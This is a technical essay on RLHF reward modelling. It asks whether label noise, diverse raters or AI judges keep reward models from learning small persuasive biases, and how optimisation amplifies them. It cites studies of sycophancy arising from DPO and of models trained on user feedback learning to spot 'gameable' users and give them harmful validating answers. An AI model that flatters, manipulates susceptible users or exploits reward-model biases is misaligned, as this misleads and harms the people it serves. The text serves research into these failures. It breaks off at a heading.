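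All of this assumes the same flip rate for every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the rate depends on the content, and they estimate it from answer length, how hard the text is to predict and how close the two rewards are. If raters err mostly on close pairs, the compression result can reverse. With 40% flips on evenly matched pairs and 5% on lopsided ones, the three-point bias falls to 0.02 and the 95% preference only to 2.25, so the bias drops to about 1% of the quality gap. This is the best case for the claim that noise protects against the bias, and whether it holds depends on which pairs in a dataset are mislabeled.

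Xu and colleagues designed their estimate to stay the same when the two answers swap places, so it can describe pairs on which raters often make mistakes, but not mistakes that favor one kind of answer. Suppose the two used-car replies are equally good, and raters choose at random before any error. If 28% of the choices for the plain reply flip, but only 22% of the choices for the assured one do, the assured reply ends up with 53% of the choices. The average flip rate is 25%, the same as when the errors are random, but here the errors have created the three-point bias. A noise rate alone therefore can't show whether the errors protect against a bias or cause it.

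Wang and colleagues list social bias among the sources of noise, but they model noise as random flips that are equally likely in both directions. Their corrected training method recovers the scores a reward model would have learned without those flips. In the example, it would restore both the quality gap, to 2.94, and the bias, to 0.12, because a preference for assurance looks the same in the labels as a preference for good advice.

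### Estimates of noise in real datasets

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a tool for finding labels that look wrong given the rest of the data. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in hh-rlhf and 47.8% in SHP.

These are suspected errors, and at the top of the range they can't all be random flips. If 39% of the choices in hh-rlhf had flipped at random, no method could predict more than 61% of them, since the flips would be unpredictable. But Sharma and colleagues' regression predicted 71.3% on the helpfulness part of the same dataset. Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a separate sample with its own label, which may explain part of the excess. A mediocre answer that beat a worse one is correctly labeled in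 its comparison but looks mislabeled when considered alone.

If 47.8% of SHP's labels were literally flipped, that would support the ceiling argument. Flips at that rate would leave about 4% of any effect, so detecting a three-point bias would take more than a million informative comparisons, and the dataset has about 355,000 samples. But the same noise would reduce a 95% preference to 52%, so a reward model that learned so little about persuasion would learn almost nothing about quality either.

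Afsharrad and colleagues tested how much label noise a reward model can withstand. They took HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters compare answers on a seven-level scale from much worse to much better, and replaced some of the labels with random ones. They then measured how often the reward model scored the better answer higher on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models.

| Share of labels replaced at random | Average RewardBench accuracy |
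|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 53.2% |

Replacing half the labels with random draws from seven levels flips about 21% of the choices, because a random draw favors the wrong response three times in seven. With that much noise, the reward model still ranked three quarters of the pairs correctly after training on fewer than 9,000 comparisons. If it can learn broad preferences from these labels, it can also learn a consistent preference for a common tone, although Afsharrad and colleagues didn't measure any particular bias.

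A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may understate the harm that label noise does later in training. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% increase in flipped labels lowered alignment performance, measured by the trained model's win rate, by as much as 30%.

### The "systematic shift" experiment

In a second experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues tested what they call systematic shift noise, a name that suggests a direct test of consistent bias. They moved labels by one level on the seven-level scale, and accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6% even when they moved every label. They conclude that the reward model absorbs systematic biases.

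However, each label is equally likely to shift up or down, so the errors cancel over many comparisons, and a slight preference usually stays on the correct side or becomes a tie. This mild label noise resembles that of a rater who can't decide between "better" and "slightly better", so the result is weak evidence about a rater who leans toward one kind of answer.

Some directional errors cancel. A rater who grades everything one level too generously adds the same amount to both answers, so the comparison doesn't change. A rater who favors whichever answer comes first does no lasting harm if the order is random. But if every label moves one level toward the more assured answer, the reward model can fit the labels best by giving assurance a higher score. Afsharrad and colleagues' method also learns where on the reward scale "slightly better" ends and "better" begins, but it uses the same boundaries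 for every pair, so it can't correct an error that depends on tone. Their setup would suit a test of consistent bias if the label shift depended on a feature of the answers and the experiment measured the score the reward model gave that feature.

The results also show how much accuracy varies between runs. It was 80.8% with 75% of the labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted. Since more noise can't have helped, differences of three or four points between runs probably mean little, including the drop from 84.3% to 80.4% in the random-label experiment.

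### When noise does protect

A small dataset is the clearest case where label noise can keep the reward model from learning the bias. HelpSteer2 has 8,677 training comparisons. If the two answers differ in tone in half of them, about 4,300 are informative. That is enough to learn a three-point bias from clean labels, but only half of what is needed when 25% of labels are flipped. A developer who adds a few thousand expert labels for a narrow purpose, or who worries about a feature found in one answer in a thousand, can reasonably expect that the reward model won't learn a three-point bias reliably. It may still learn a false preference by chance, in either direction.

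A weak feature also does little to improve the reward model's predictions. Learning that the assured reply wins 53% of the time lowers the average loss on each informative comparison by 0.0018, from 0.693, while learning a 95% preference lowers it by 0.495. Any constraint that limits how much detail the reward model learns, such as a penalty on large parameters or a very small model, will tend to keep it from learning the tone preference first. This protection weakens as the dataset grows, because the gain adds up over all informative comparisons while a fixed penalty stays the same.

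Early stopping, which ends training before the reward model memorizes individual labels, protects less against this bias than it seems to. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn general patterns first and fit noisy examples later. A persuasive tone that appears in thousands of answers is a general pattern, so early stopping keeps the model from memorizing flipped labels but not from learning to favor the tone. In a simple reward model that adds up a score for each feature, each score at first grows in proportion to how far raters' preference for the feature is from 50%. Early in training, a tone that raters prefer 53% of the time therefore has 6.7% of the score of an equally common quality difference that they prefer 95% of the time, compared with 4% at the end of training. Early stopping does hold back rare features, because the score of a feature that separates 1% of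 the pairs grows a hundredth as fast as that of an equally preferred feature that separates all of them.

A developer can check whether the reward model learned the bias by using the finished model to score the answers from the matched-pair test. If raters chose the assured version 53% of the time, the assured answers should score about 0.12 higher on average than the plain ones. A gap near zero means that noise, or something else in training, kept the model from learning the bias.

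### Reward models that overweight a feature

The learned gap can also be larger than the raters' preference. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features common in AI-written answers: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It first examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several widely used reward models. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time, a gap of 0.64 in log-odds. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, a gap of 0.18.

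They then made controlled pairs. For 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote an answer to increase the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the same data scored it. The reward models preferred the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features and all the models, including three AI systems acting as judges, the model's preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

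Part of this apparent exaggeration comes from the counting method. A reward model that had learned the 0.18 for jargon exactly would score the jargon-heavy version higher in every matched pair, for a preference rate of 100%, even though raters chose jargon only 54.4% of the time. The preference rate is therefore almost useless for measuring how strongly a reward model favors a feature. The size of the score gap would be more informative.

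The correlations are stronger evidence. In the controlled pairs, the average correlation between a feature and the human choice was −0.12, so raters slightly disliked these features on average when nothing else differed. For a strong reward model, it was +0.36. Jargon was less popular with raters in the controlled pairs than in the training data, probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise, so the reward model learned to reward jargon when raters were choosing the expertise. A matched-pair test on raters could then find no persuasive effect even though the reward model would push the policy toward jargon.

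For sycophancy, however, the reward models preferred the flattering version about as often as the human judges did, or less often. The three AI judges preferred it roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Developers who use an AI judge's labels may therefore train their reward model on a much larger bias than the one they measured in humans.

With only 100 pairs per feature, a human preference rate has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The 54.4% for jargon differs reliably from 50% only if at least 490 or so of the 2,500 comparisons differed in jargon, whereas the 65.5% for lists would need fewer than 40 such comparisons. The pairs were also short English exchanges, and the rewriting may exaggerate the features. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on more rewritten pairs, which reduced several of the biases.

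### Sycophancy from comparisons that look neutral

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a preference that, unlike jargon, isn't visible in the training data. They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. One stage of its training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model. Blank and colleagues asked each version 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object, for instance by claiming that a textbook says otherwise. The model changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it.

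The comparisons contained no obvious cause. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of the winning answers and 6.4% of the losing ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim, that answer won 10.6% of the time, so by this measure the labels lean toward correction. Only 11 of about 260,000 comparisons involved a user correcting a fact, and none of the 11 winning answers gave in to a wrong objection.

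The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every winning answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every losing one. On the same test, the large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When the large model writes all the winners and the small one writes all the losers, the reward that best explains the labels is the logarithm of how many times likelier the large model is than the small one to write a given answer. Any habit that distinguishes the two models can enter that reward, including habits that the training prompts never bring out.

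Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the labels. Training on this half of the data gave a sycophancy rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation among the trained models. Six related training methods produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO, while supervised training on the winning answers alone produced less than half the increase.

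The signal was spread thinly over the data. Removing the 60,000 comparisons that a detection method ranked as most responsible did not reduce the effect, and it took at least 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons to produce the full effect. A developer therefore can't remove a preference like this by finding and deleting the bad examples.

The result of Blank and colleagues shows that training can learn a bias even when none is visible in the labels, which the ceiling argument might otherwise lead readers to doubt. It isn't evidence that reward models learn persuasion, because there were no raters to persuade in that half of the data. It also conflicts with the result of Shapira and colleagues less than it appears to. Shapira and colleagues describe an ideal reward on the same kind of prompts that the raters judged, whereas Blank and colleagues tested behavior in a situation that hardly occurs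 in the data.

The effect was also weaker when the answers came from many sources. In the other half of OLMo 3's data, GPT-4.1 picked winners and losers from a pool of 23 models, and training on that half alone produced less than half the increase. Tülu 3, an earlier open model whose comparisons all came from a similar mixed pool, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. When Blank and colleagues regenerated Tülu's comparisons with the same large and small Qwen models, its sycophancy more than doubled. They tested only models of seven to eight billion parameters and a single kind of exchange, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

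## Checking whether diverse raters cancel the bias

The calculations so far treat the raters as one average person who picks the assured reply 53% of the time. The argument from a persuasion ceiling assumes that differences between real raters cancel persuasive effects before the reward model can learn them. Some effects do cancel, but others remain however many raters there are, because they push every rater in the same direction.

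### Shared and personal bias

A rater who picks the assured version in 58% of matched pairs has a bias of eight points toward assurance. Every rater's bias splits into two parts:

bias of one rater = shared part + personal part

The shared part of the bias is its average over all the people a developer might hire, and the personal part is how far a given rater differs from that average. The personal parts average zero over everyone, so they mostly cancel in a pool of m raters who do equal amounts of work. Their average in the pool is typically about τ/√m in size, where τ is their standard deviation, while the shared part stays the same however many raters are added.

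Suppose the shared part is three points and τ is ten. With 40 raters, about as many as Ouyang and colleagues hired, the personal parts typically shift the pool's bias by about 1.6 points. With 1,000 raters, they shift it by about 0.3. Hiring more raters therefore brings the pool's bias closer to three points rather than zero.

A small pool can also lean by chance. If the shared part were zero, a pool of 40 such raters would still lean at least three points in either direction about 6% of the time. More comparisons from the same 40 people would not correct this, because each person's tastes stay the same across comparisons.

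The matched-pair test can separate the two parts if each rater judges many pairs. Suppose the 9,600 choices mentioned earlier come from 40 raters who judge 240 pairs each. Chance alone would give their individual win rates a standard deviation of about three points, so a standard deviation of ten points would reveal real differences between raters. The overall average gives the bias of these 40 raters to within about one point, which is the relevant number if they also supply the training labels. The same average could easily be off by three points as a forecast for the next 40 raters.

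Real raters differ a lot. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. After the researchers set aside pairs on which every preference was slight, raters still disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then noted the reasons for disagreement in samples of these pairs, often finding several for one pair. Length was a reason in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while mistakes in the answers were a reason in only 14% and 24%. Much of the disagreement that the previous section counted as label noise is therefore probably a difference in taste, which supports the case for diversity, since opposite tastes offset each other.

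But people can disagree about length and still prefer longer answers on average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that raters often disagreed about length on individual pairs, and they cite earlier findings of this average preference in RLHF data. Raters share the average preference, and their personal preferences vary around it.

Some biases are hard to notice because raters share them. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied human labels of whether a summary is faithful to its source. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. They had five AI judges check every sentence in four benchmarks, then tested whether this strict rule or the average verdict over the sentences better matched the human labels. The average matched better for all five judges on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. An annotator then reviewed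 a sample of summaries that people had accepted but all five judges had faulted, and confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as unfaithful. If raters of chat answers also judge by the average, they will often pass an answer with nine true claims and one false one, and so will additional raters. These benchmarks used yes-or-no labels, however, so they don't show how large the effect would be in comparisons.

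### Raters on both sides of an issue

Suppose half the raters favor rent control and half oppose it. Users ask about it, and half of them also favor it. Each comparison sets an answer that supports rent control against an equally good one that opposes it. Raters lean ten points toward their own side, and they also lean three points toward whichever answer agrees with the user. (The figures are invented.) The answer that supports rent control then wins this share of comparisons:

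| | User favors rent control | User opposes rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Rater favors rent control | 63% | 57% |
| Rater opposes rent control | 43% | 37% |
| Average over raters | 53% | 47% |

Over all four cells, the answer that supports rent control wins exactly half the time, so the raters' political leanings cancel out, even though they were more than three times as strong as the preference for agreement. But the answer that matches the user's view wins 53% of comparisons, whether the user favors or opposes rent control. Both halves of the pool prefer agreement, so averaging over them doesn't reduce that preference. A reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so it can learn to add 0.12 for matching the user's view while staying neutral on rent control.

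Changing the mix of raters doesn't reduce sycophancy. If 70% of them favored rent control, the supporting answer would win 57% of comparisons with users who favor it and 51% with users who oppose it. The reward would lean four points toward rent control, but the preference for agreement would still be three points. Recruiting equal numbers from both sides removes the political slant but not the preference for agreement.

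Shapira and colleagues make the same point about their bias statistic B, which can be positive for prompts that express opposite views on the same topic. A reward model can then learn to reward agreement even when its data covers both sides. They are discussing false beliefs rather than matters of opinion, but the arithmetic is the same.

### When the rater also wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would favor answers that agree with a stranger. A rater may prefer the answer that feels more supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, which favors agreement whenever the rater and user share a belief.

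In the table, a rater's own side had no effect on average because it was unrelated to the user's side. If people judge answers to their own questions, the two sides always match, so only two of the four cells remain. Raters who favor rent control pick the supporting answer 63% of the time, and raters who oppose it pick the opposing answer 63% of the time. The agreeing answer is now 13 points above an even split, or 0.53 in log-odds, although no individual rater has changed. The ten points that used to cancel are now part of the shared bias.

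Shapira and colleagues conjecture on these grounds that training is more sycophantic when the prompt's author is also the rater, but their experiments don't test this. The size of the effect would depend on how much raters favor their own beliefs, which we can't estimate from the invented ten points. In many chat products, the user who asked the question also rates the answer by clicking thumbs-up.

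Having people rate answers only to prompts they didn't write is one possible correction, but it would leave the preference for supportive answers in place. It would also fail where a false belief is common. For example, one prompt that Shapira and colleagues use comes from a user who thinks that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and independent raters may well think so too.

### What a strongly opposed minority can do

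A mild majority preference can cancel against a strong minority one. Suppose most raters choose the assured reply 53% of the time, and the rest, who find the tone presumptuous, choose it 20% of the time. Let d be the dissenters' share of the judgments. The two groups cancel when

(1 − d) × 53 + d × 20 = 50

which gives d = 3/33, or about 9%. In general, a majority lean of a points cancels against a minority lean of c points in the other direction when the minority's share is a / (a + c).

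| How often dissenters choose the assured reply | Share of dissenters that cancels a 3-point majority bias |
|---|---|
| 40% | 23.1% |
| 20% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 6.3% |
| Never | 5.7% |

The strongest argument for diverse raters is that a few informed dissenters can offset a slight bias in everyone else, which should reassure developers about some kinds of bias. If one rater in ten knows the subject and reliably rejects a wrong answer that flatters the user, the flattery earns no reward even if the other nine slightly like it. A smaller majority bias takes fewer dissenters to offset, so a persuasion ceiling helps here.

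The last row shows that however strongly raters object to a feature, they can at most choose the other answer every time, which is 50 points below an even split. Cancelling a three-point bias therefore requires at least about 6% of the pool to reject the feature every time. If only 2% of raters never choose a feature that the others choose 53% of the time, it still wins 51.9% of comparisons.

For the bias to cancel, the dissenters also have to be in the pool. A developer who dismisses raters for disagreeing too often with their colleagues may dismiss the people who cancel it. Dropping contested pairs has a similar effect. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the original public release of HelpSteer2 excludes pairs with high disagreement.

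The bias can also cancel on average but remain on particular prompts. In the earlier invented example, the assured version won 51% of comparisons on nine types of prompt and 71% on health questions. If dissenters who choose it 20% of the time make up 9.1% of the pool, its win rate falls to 48.2% on the nine types and 66.4% on health questions. The overall average is then exactly 50%, but a policy trained on this reward would still learn to sound assured about health, where the assured version has an advantage of 0.68 in log-odds. Cancelling the bias on health questions would require 41% of the raters to be dissenters.

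A 50% result in a matched-pair test can mean that raters don't care about the feature, or that they care strongly but are divided. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that one comparison per rater can't distinguish these cases, but two can, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The difference matters when the pool changes, because indifferent raters stay at 50% while a divided pool shifts when some dissenters leave. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version about half the time, but no participant judged more than three pairs in a study, so it is hard to know whether they were indifferent or divided.

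### Raters who share working conditions

The dissenter calculation is a special case of a mixture formula. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the shift in the average preference as f × δ, where f is the share of judgments that some condition affects and δ is how many points it moves them. With several groups, the shift is the sum of these products. In the example, 90.9% × 3 points minus 9.1% × 30 points gives zero.

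In their own example, they suspect that raters under stressful working conditions come to favor answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They expect δ to be large on prompts about crisis or loneliness and near zero on neutral ones, so f × δ for the whole dataset would understate the effect on the crisis and loneliness prompts, where it matters most.

Raters often belong to groups with the same employer, instructions and schedule, and members of a group may judge more alike than strangers do. To see what that costs, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a correction from survey statistics, the Kish design effect. For groups of n people who each give one judgment, with correlation ρ between members of a group, the correction divides the number of raters by

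1 + (n − 1) × ρ

They work it out for 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with the three-point shift from their earlier illustration:

| Correlation within a group | Effective number of independent raters | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 points |
| 0.1 | 48 | 3 points |
| 0.2 | 25 | 3 points |

Clustering does not change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

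Clustering does not protect against bias. Although 48 raters' worth of evidence is too little to detect a three-point effect, the reward model still fits the labels it has, including any lean that a group of 200 raters happens to share. With 48 effective raters, the observed win rate typically misses the true one by about seven points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent raters. If the correlation comes from a lasting taste for some feature, the pool could easily lean several points toward or away from it despite the large headcount, even if people in general are neutral.

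### How a reward model combines mixed raters

When raters disagree, a single score per answer has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that ordinary preference learning does this with the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random rival answer to the same prompt. Halpern and colleagues show why in a short proof. Training raises or lowers each answer's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the final scores rank the answers by how often they win.

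Suppose raters compare a gushing reply to a user's business plan, a warm but honest one, and a blunt one. Of these raters, 60% rank them gushing, warm, blunt, and 40% rank them warm, blunt, gushing. The gushing reply beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda score, which is its average win rate against the other replies, is 60%. The warm reply beats the gushing one 40% of the time and the blunt one every time, so its score is 70%. The blunt reply scores 20%. The reward model ranks the warm reply first, although a majority of raters prefer the gushing one to it.

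According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda favors the answer that no group strongly objects to and ranks polarizing answers lower. Dissenters therefore have real influence over the reward for open flattery, but much less over the reward for a version they barely mind. Suppose a subtler form of assurance wins 52% of the majority's choices and 45% of the dissenters'. With 9.1% dissenters, it wins 51.4% overall, while the cruder form from the earlier example wins exactly 50%. A policy trained on this reward gains by moving from the crude form to the subtle one. This resembles the five-level study, where answers short of open flattery got the best ratings.

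Small groups lose influence for a different reason. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, predicts that Borda-like averaging will smooth away preferences that are rare but important. The objection of the 2% who never accept a feature is an example, since it lowers the feature's score by about one point.

The protection also depends on which other answers the raters saw. Suppose the comparisons include four paraphrases of the warm reply, which raters find equally good, and every pair appears equally often. Most of each paraphrase's comparisons are now against other versions of the same reply, which it beats half the time, so its score falls to 58%. The gushing reply still beats every other answer 60% of the time, so it now ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a known weakness of the Borda count and consider the problem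 especially likely with language models, which often produce many wordings of one answer.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they train the reward model. With enough raters per pair, the reward then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the business-plan example, the gushing reply wins both of its contests 60 to 40, so it ranks first regardless of the other 40%'s objections. Majority voting has a smaller effect with few raters per pair. Five independent raters turn a 53% preference into a 55.6% chance of winning the vote, which raises the reward difference from 0.12 to 0.23. Voting enlarges a modest quality gap by about the same factor, so the bias gains little relative to quality, but the bias shows up reliably with fewer pairs.

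Real reward models may pass on even less of the raters' disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on either majority votes or all the individual labels. Both kinds of model favored one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on pairs where raters agreed. Some of that confidence may be justified, because a divided pair can still have a three-to-one majority. But even with every label kept, using small score differences to identify the divided pairs worked slightly worse than chance.

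The Borda result also assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. An actual reward model computes scores from features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the other, because that ranking lets it fit the rest of the data better and so lowers the total training loss. Unanimous rejection is strong evidence of a low reward but doesn't guarantee one.

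### AI judges as one rater repeated

A developer who takes all labels from one AI judge in effect has a single rater. Asking the judge the same question a hundred times averages out its random variation but leaves its biases unchanged, and there is no second rater with different biases to offset them.

Adding other AI models helps less than one would expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often the errors of nine AI judges coincided and found that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. The shared errors also leaned toward "contradiction", which accounted for 51% of them but was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items. The figure of 2.2 comes from the Kish formula, with the nine judges treated as one group with an average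 correlation of 0.39. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Using judges from different model families, changing the prompt style or using a different training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Both results concern errors in general, so they show that AI judges share errors but not whether those errors favor persuasive answers.

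Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the bias toward agreement directly, and their AI judges chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time. If those rates carried over to training labels, the reward for flattery would be between 1.1 and 1.7 in log-odds. The mixture formula shows that even a small share of such labels shifts the average. If people choose the flattering answer 50% of the time and an AI judge chooses it 80% of the time, replacing a tenth of the human labels with the judge's raises the average by 0.1 × 30, or three percentage points.

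These figures come from early-2025 models and from prompts that a language model wrote to express an opinion, so another judge or mix of prompts could give a different result. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or AI oversight, which might not inherit human raters' biases. That could work if the judge applies a rule such as "do not reward agreement with a false claim", but not if it relies on its own bias toward flattery.

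AI judges also tend to pick a winner when human raters are divided. On MultiPref, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 73.8% of the pairs where raters were divided and 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. When raters disagreed over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Its labels therefore mostly favored compliance on pairs where a mixed group of people would have supplied labels on both sides.

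### Users who are easier to sway

All of these averages rest on the assumption that the policy can't tell who will rate its answer. That assumption fails when users rate the answers to their own messages, because the conversation reveals something about the rater.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. In one therapy-like setting, a few users were "gameable", meaning that they gave good ratings to answers that encouraged harmful behavior. Even when gameable users were only 2% of the population, the trained model learned to recognize them from earlier in the conversation, behaved harmfully with them, and treated everyone else normally. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares.

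Majority disapproval of a harmful answer does not protect the users who prefer it if the policy can identify them. Suppose 2% of users choose a harmful validating answer 90% of the time, and the other 98% choose it 30% of the time. Overall it wins 31.2% of comparisons, so the pooled reward clearly favors the alternative. But if the conversation identifies the 2%, the reward for validating them is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and the policy can collect it without losing reward from the other users. The bias also stops cancelling between the majority and dissenters when the policy can recognize dissenters, because it will be plain with them and assured with everyone else, and both groups will rate it highly.

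Separate raters make this kind of targeting much harder, because nothing in the user's message reveals who will judge the answer. But the targeting can return if the developer always sends certain prompts to the same people. When one team labels all the health questions, raters on other teams who disagree can't offset its bias, and the reward model can learn that team's preferences on health questions.

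## Calculating how optimization enlarges a small bias

Suppose the raters' biases don't cancel out, and the reward model scores a confident-sounding reply 0.12 higher than an equally good plain one. How often the trained policy sounds confident then depends on how strongly training pushes it toward high scores. For an ideal training run, a short formula gives this frequency exactly.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

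Let b stand for 1/λ, so that b measures optimization pressure and grows as the KL penalty weakens. For each prompt, the policy that does best on the training objective, average reward minus the penalty, is

optimal probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(b × r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of answer y. Z is the average of exp(b × r) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

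Shapira and colleagues include a proof that no other policy does better. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives, for any policy,

average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting policy) = λ ln Z − λ × KL(policy, optimal policy)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only for the optimal policy.

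Z cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities. If one answer scores d higher than the other, training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(b × d). The same factor applies to the odds of a feature that adds d to the reward, if answers with and without it otherwise have the same distribution of rewards. With d = 0.12 and b = 10, the factor is exp(1.2), or about 3.3. If the feature is a tone found in 10% of the starting policy's answers, its odds are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 3.3 raises its share to 27%.

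| b | λ | Odds multiplied by | Share, starting from 10% | Share, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.13 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 20 | 69% | 2% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 400 | 98% | 29% |

If half of the starting policy's answers sound assured, b = 1 raises that share to 53%, matching how often raters chose the assured reply. Larger values of b exaggerate the raters' preference. At b = 10, the same preference produces a policy that sounds assured 77% of the time.

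How far the policy moves depends only on the product of d and b, and a persuasion ceiling limits d without affecting b. A one-point effect (d = 0.04) at b = 75 moves the policy as far as a three-point effect at b = 25.

The penalty restrains the tone so little because a change of tone adds little KL divergence. A policy that always uses a tone it once used 10% of the time has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from its starting point, however long its answers are. At λ = 0.02, the penalty for this change is 0.046. The policy gains 0.12 in reward on the 90% of answers that change, or 0.108 on average, which exceeds the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the penalty for switching completely would be 0.23, and the ideal policy uses the tone only 27% of the time.

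The condition about the spread of rewards matters because assured answers may also contain worse advice, a competition the next section discusses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk avoid this condition by comparing two ideal policies, one trained on biased labels and one on unbiased labels. For any two answers, even ones of very different quality, the bias multiplies the odds between them by exp(0.12 × b). They add that this describes the ideal optimum, and that only measurement can show how far a real policy moves.

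### What b stands for in practice

Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of penalties and had people rate the resulting models. Ratings were highest with λ around 0.01 to 0.02 (b between 50 and 100) and poor with no penalty or with λ = 2. If their reward model's scores were in log-odds, as its training loss implies, the ideal policy at the highest-rated settings would use a tone that adds 0.12 to the score in at least 98% of its answers. Choosing the penalty by people's ratings does little to prevent this, because people who slightly prefer the tone will also tend to rate it slightly higher.

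Real training only approximates the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that nobody computes the optimal policy for a large language model, because that would require listing every possible answer. Developers often use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers from the policy, scores them, adjusts the policy by a limited amount and repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which estimates the KL penalty token by token but adds the reward only once, at the end of the answer. PPO must therefore estimate which of several hundred tokens contributed to the score, and larger differences can easily obscure one of 0.12.

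PPO also can't reward an answer that the policy never samples. Under the formula, a tone that initially appears in one in a million answers grows by the same factor as any other, but it would probably never appear in a training run with 100,000 samples.

Training may also stop long before the policy reaches the optimum. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set λ to 0.0001, so b was 10,000, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. With that b, the formula would turn a reward difference of 0.001 into a factor of 22,000. In such a run, the number and size of the training steps probably limit the policy much more than the penalty does, and 1/λ is a poor measure of the optimization pressure.

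A developer can instead estimate an effective b from the trained model. If the reward model scores the assured tone 0.12 higher in a matched-pair test, and the tone's share of answers rises from 10% to 40% during training, the odds of an assured answer have grown sixfold. Since ln 6 is 1.79, the effective b is 1.79 / 0.12, or about 15. This calculation attributes the whole rise to the 0.12 difference, so it overstates b if assured answers also score higher for some other reason.

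A developer can apply more optimization pressure when the reward model is better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared reward models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters at several penalties. It reports that overall performance dropped sharply with the smaller model as the penalty shrank, while the larger one held up better and reached higher scores at a weaker penalty. A larger reward model helps with most errors, but there is no reason to expect it to make a smaller error about a preference that the raters really hold. A developer who weakens the penalty because the reward model is reliable also amplifies that preference.

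In the same experiments, scores on AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares answers, were highest at the weakest penalty. This is probably because the reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so more optimization against them produced answers GPT-4 liked better. A judge with the same preferences as the raters will tend to rate answers that exaggerate those preferences as better.

### Best-of-16

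Best-of-N has no λ. The effect of a 0.12 bias depends instead on how much else separates the N candidates.

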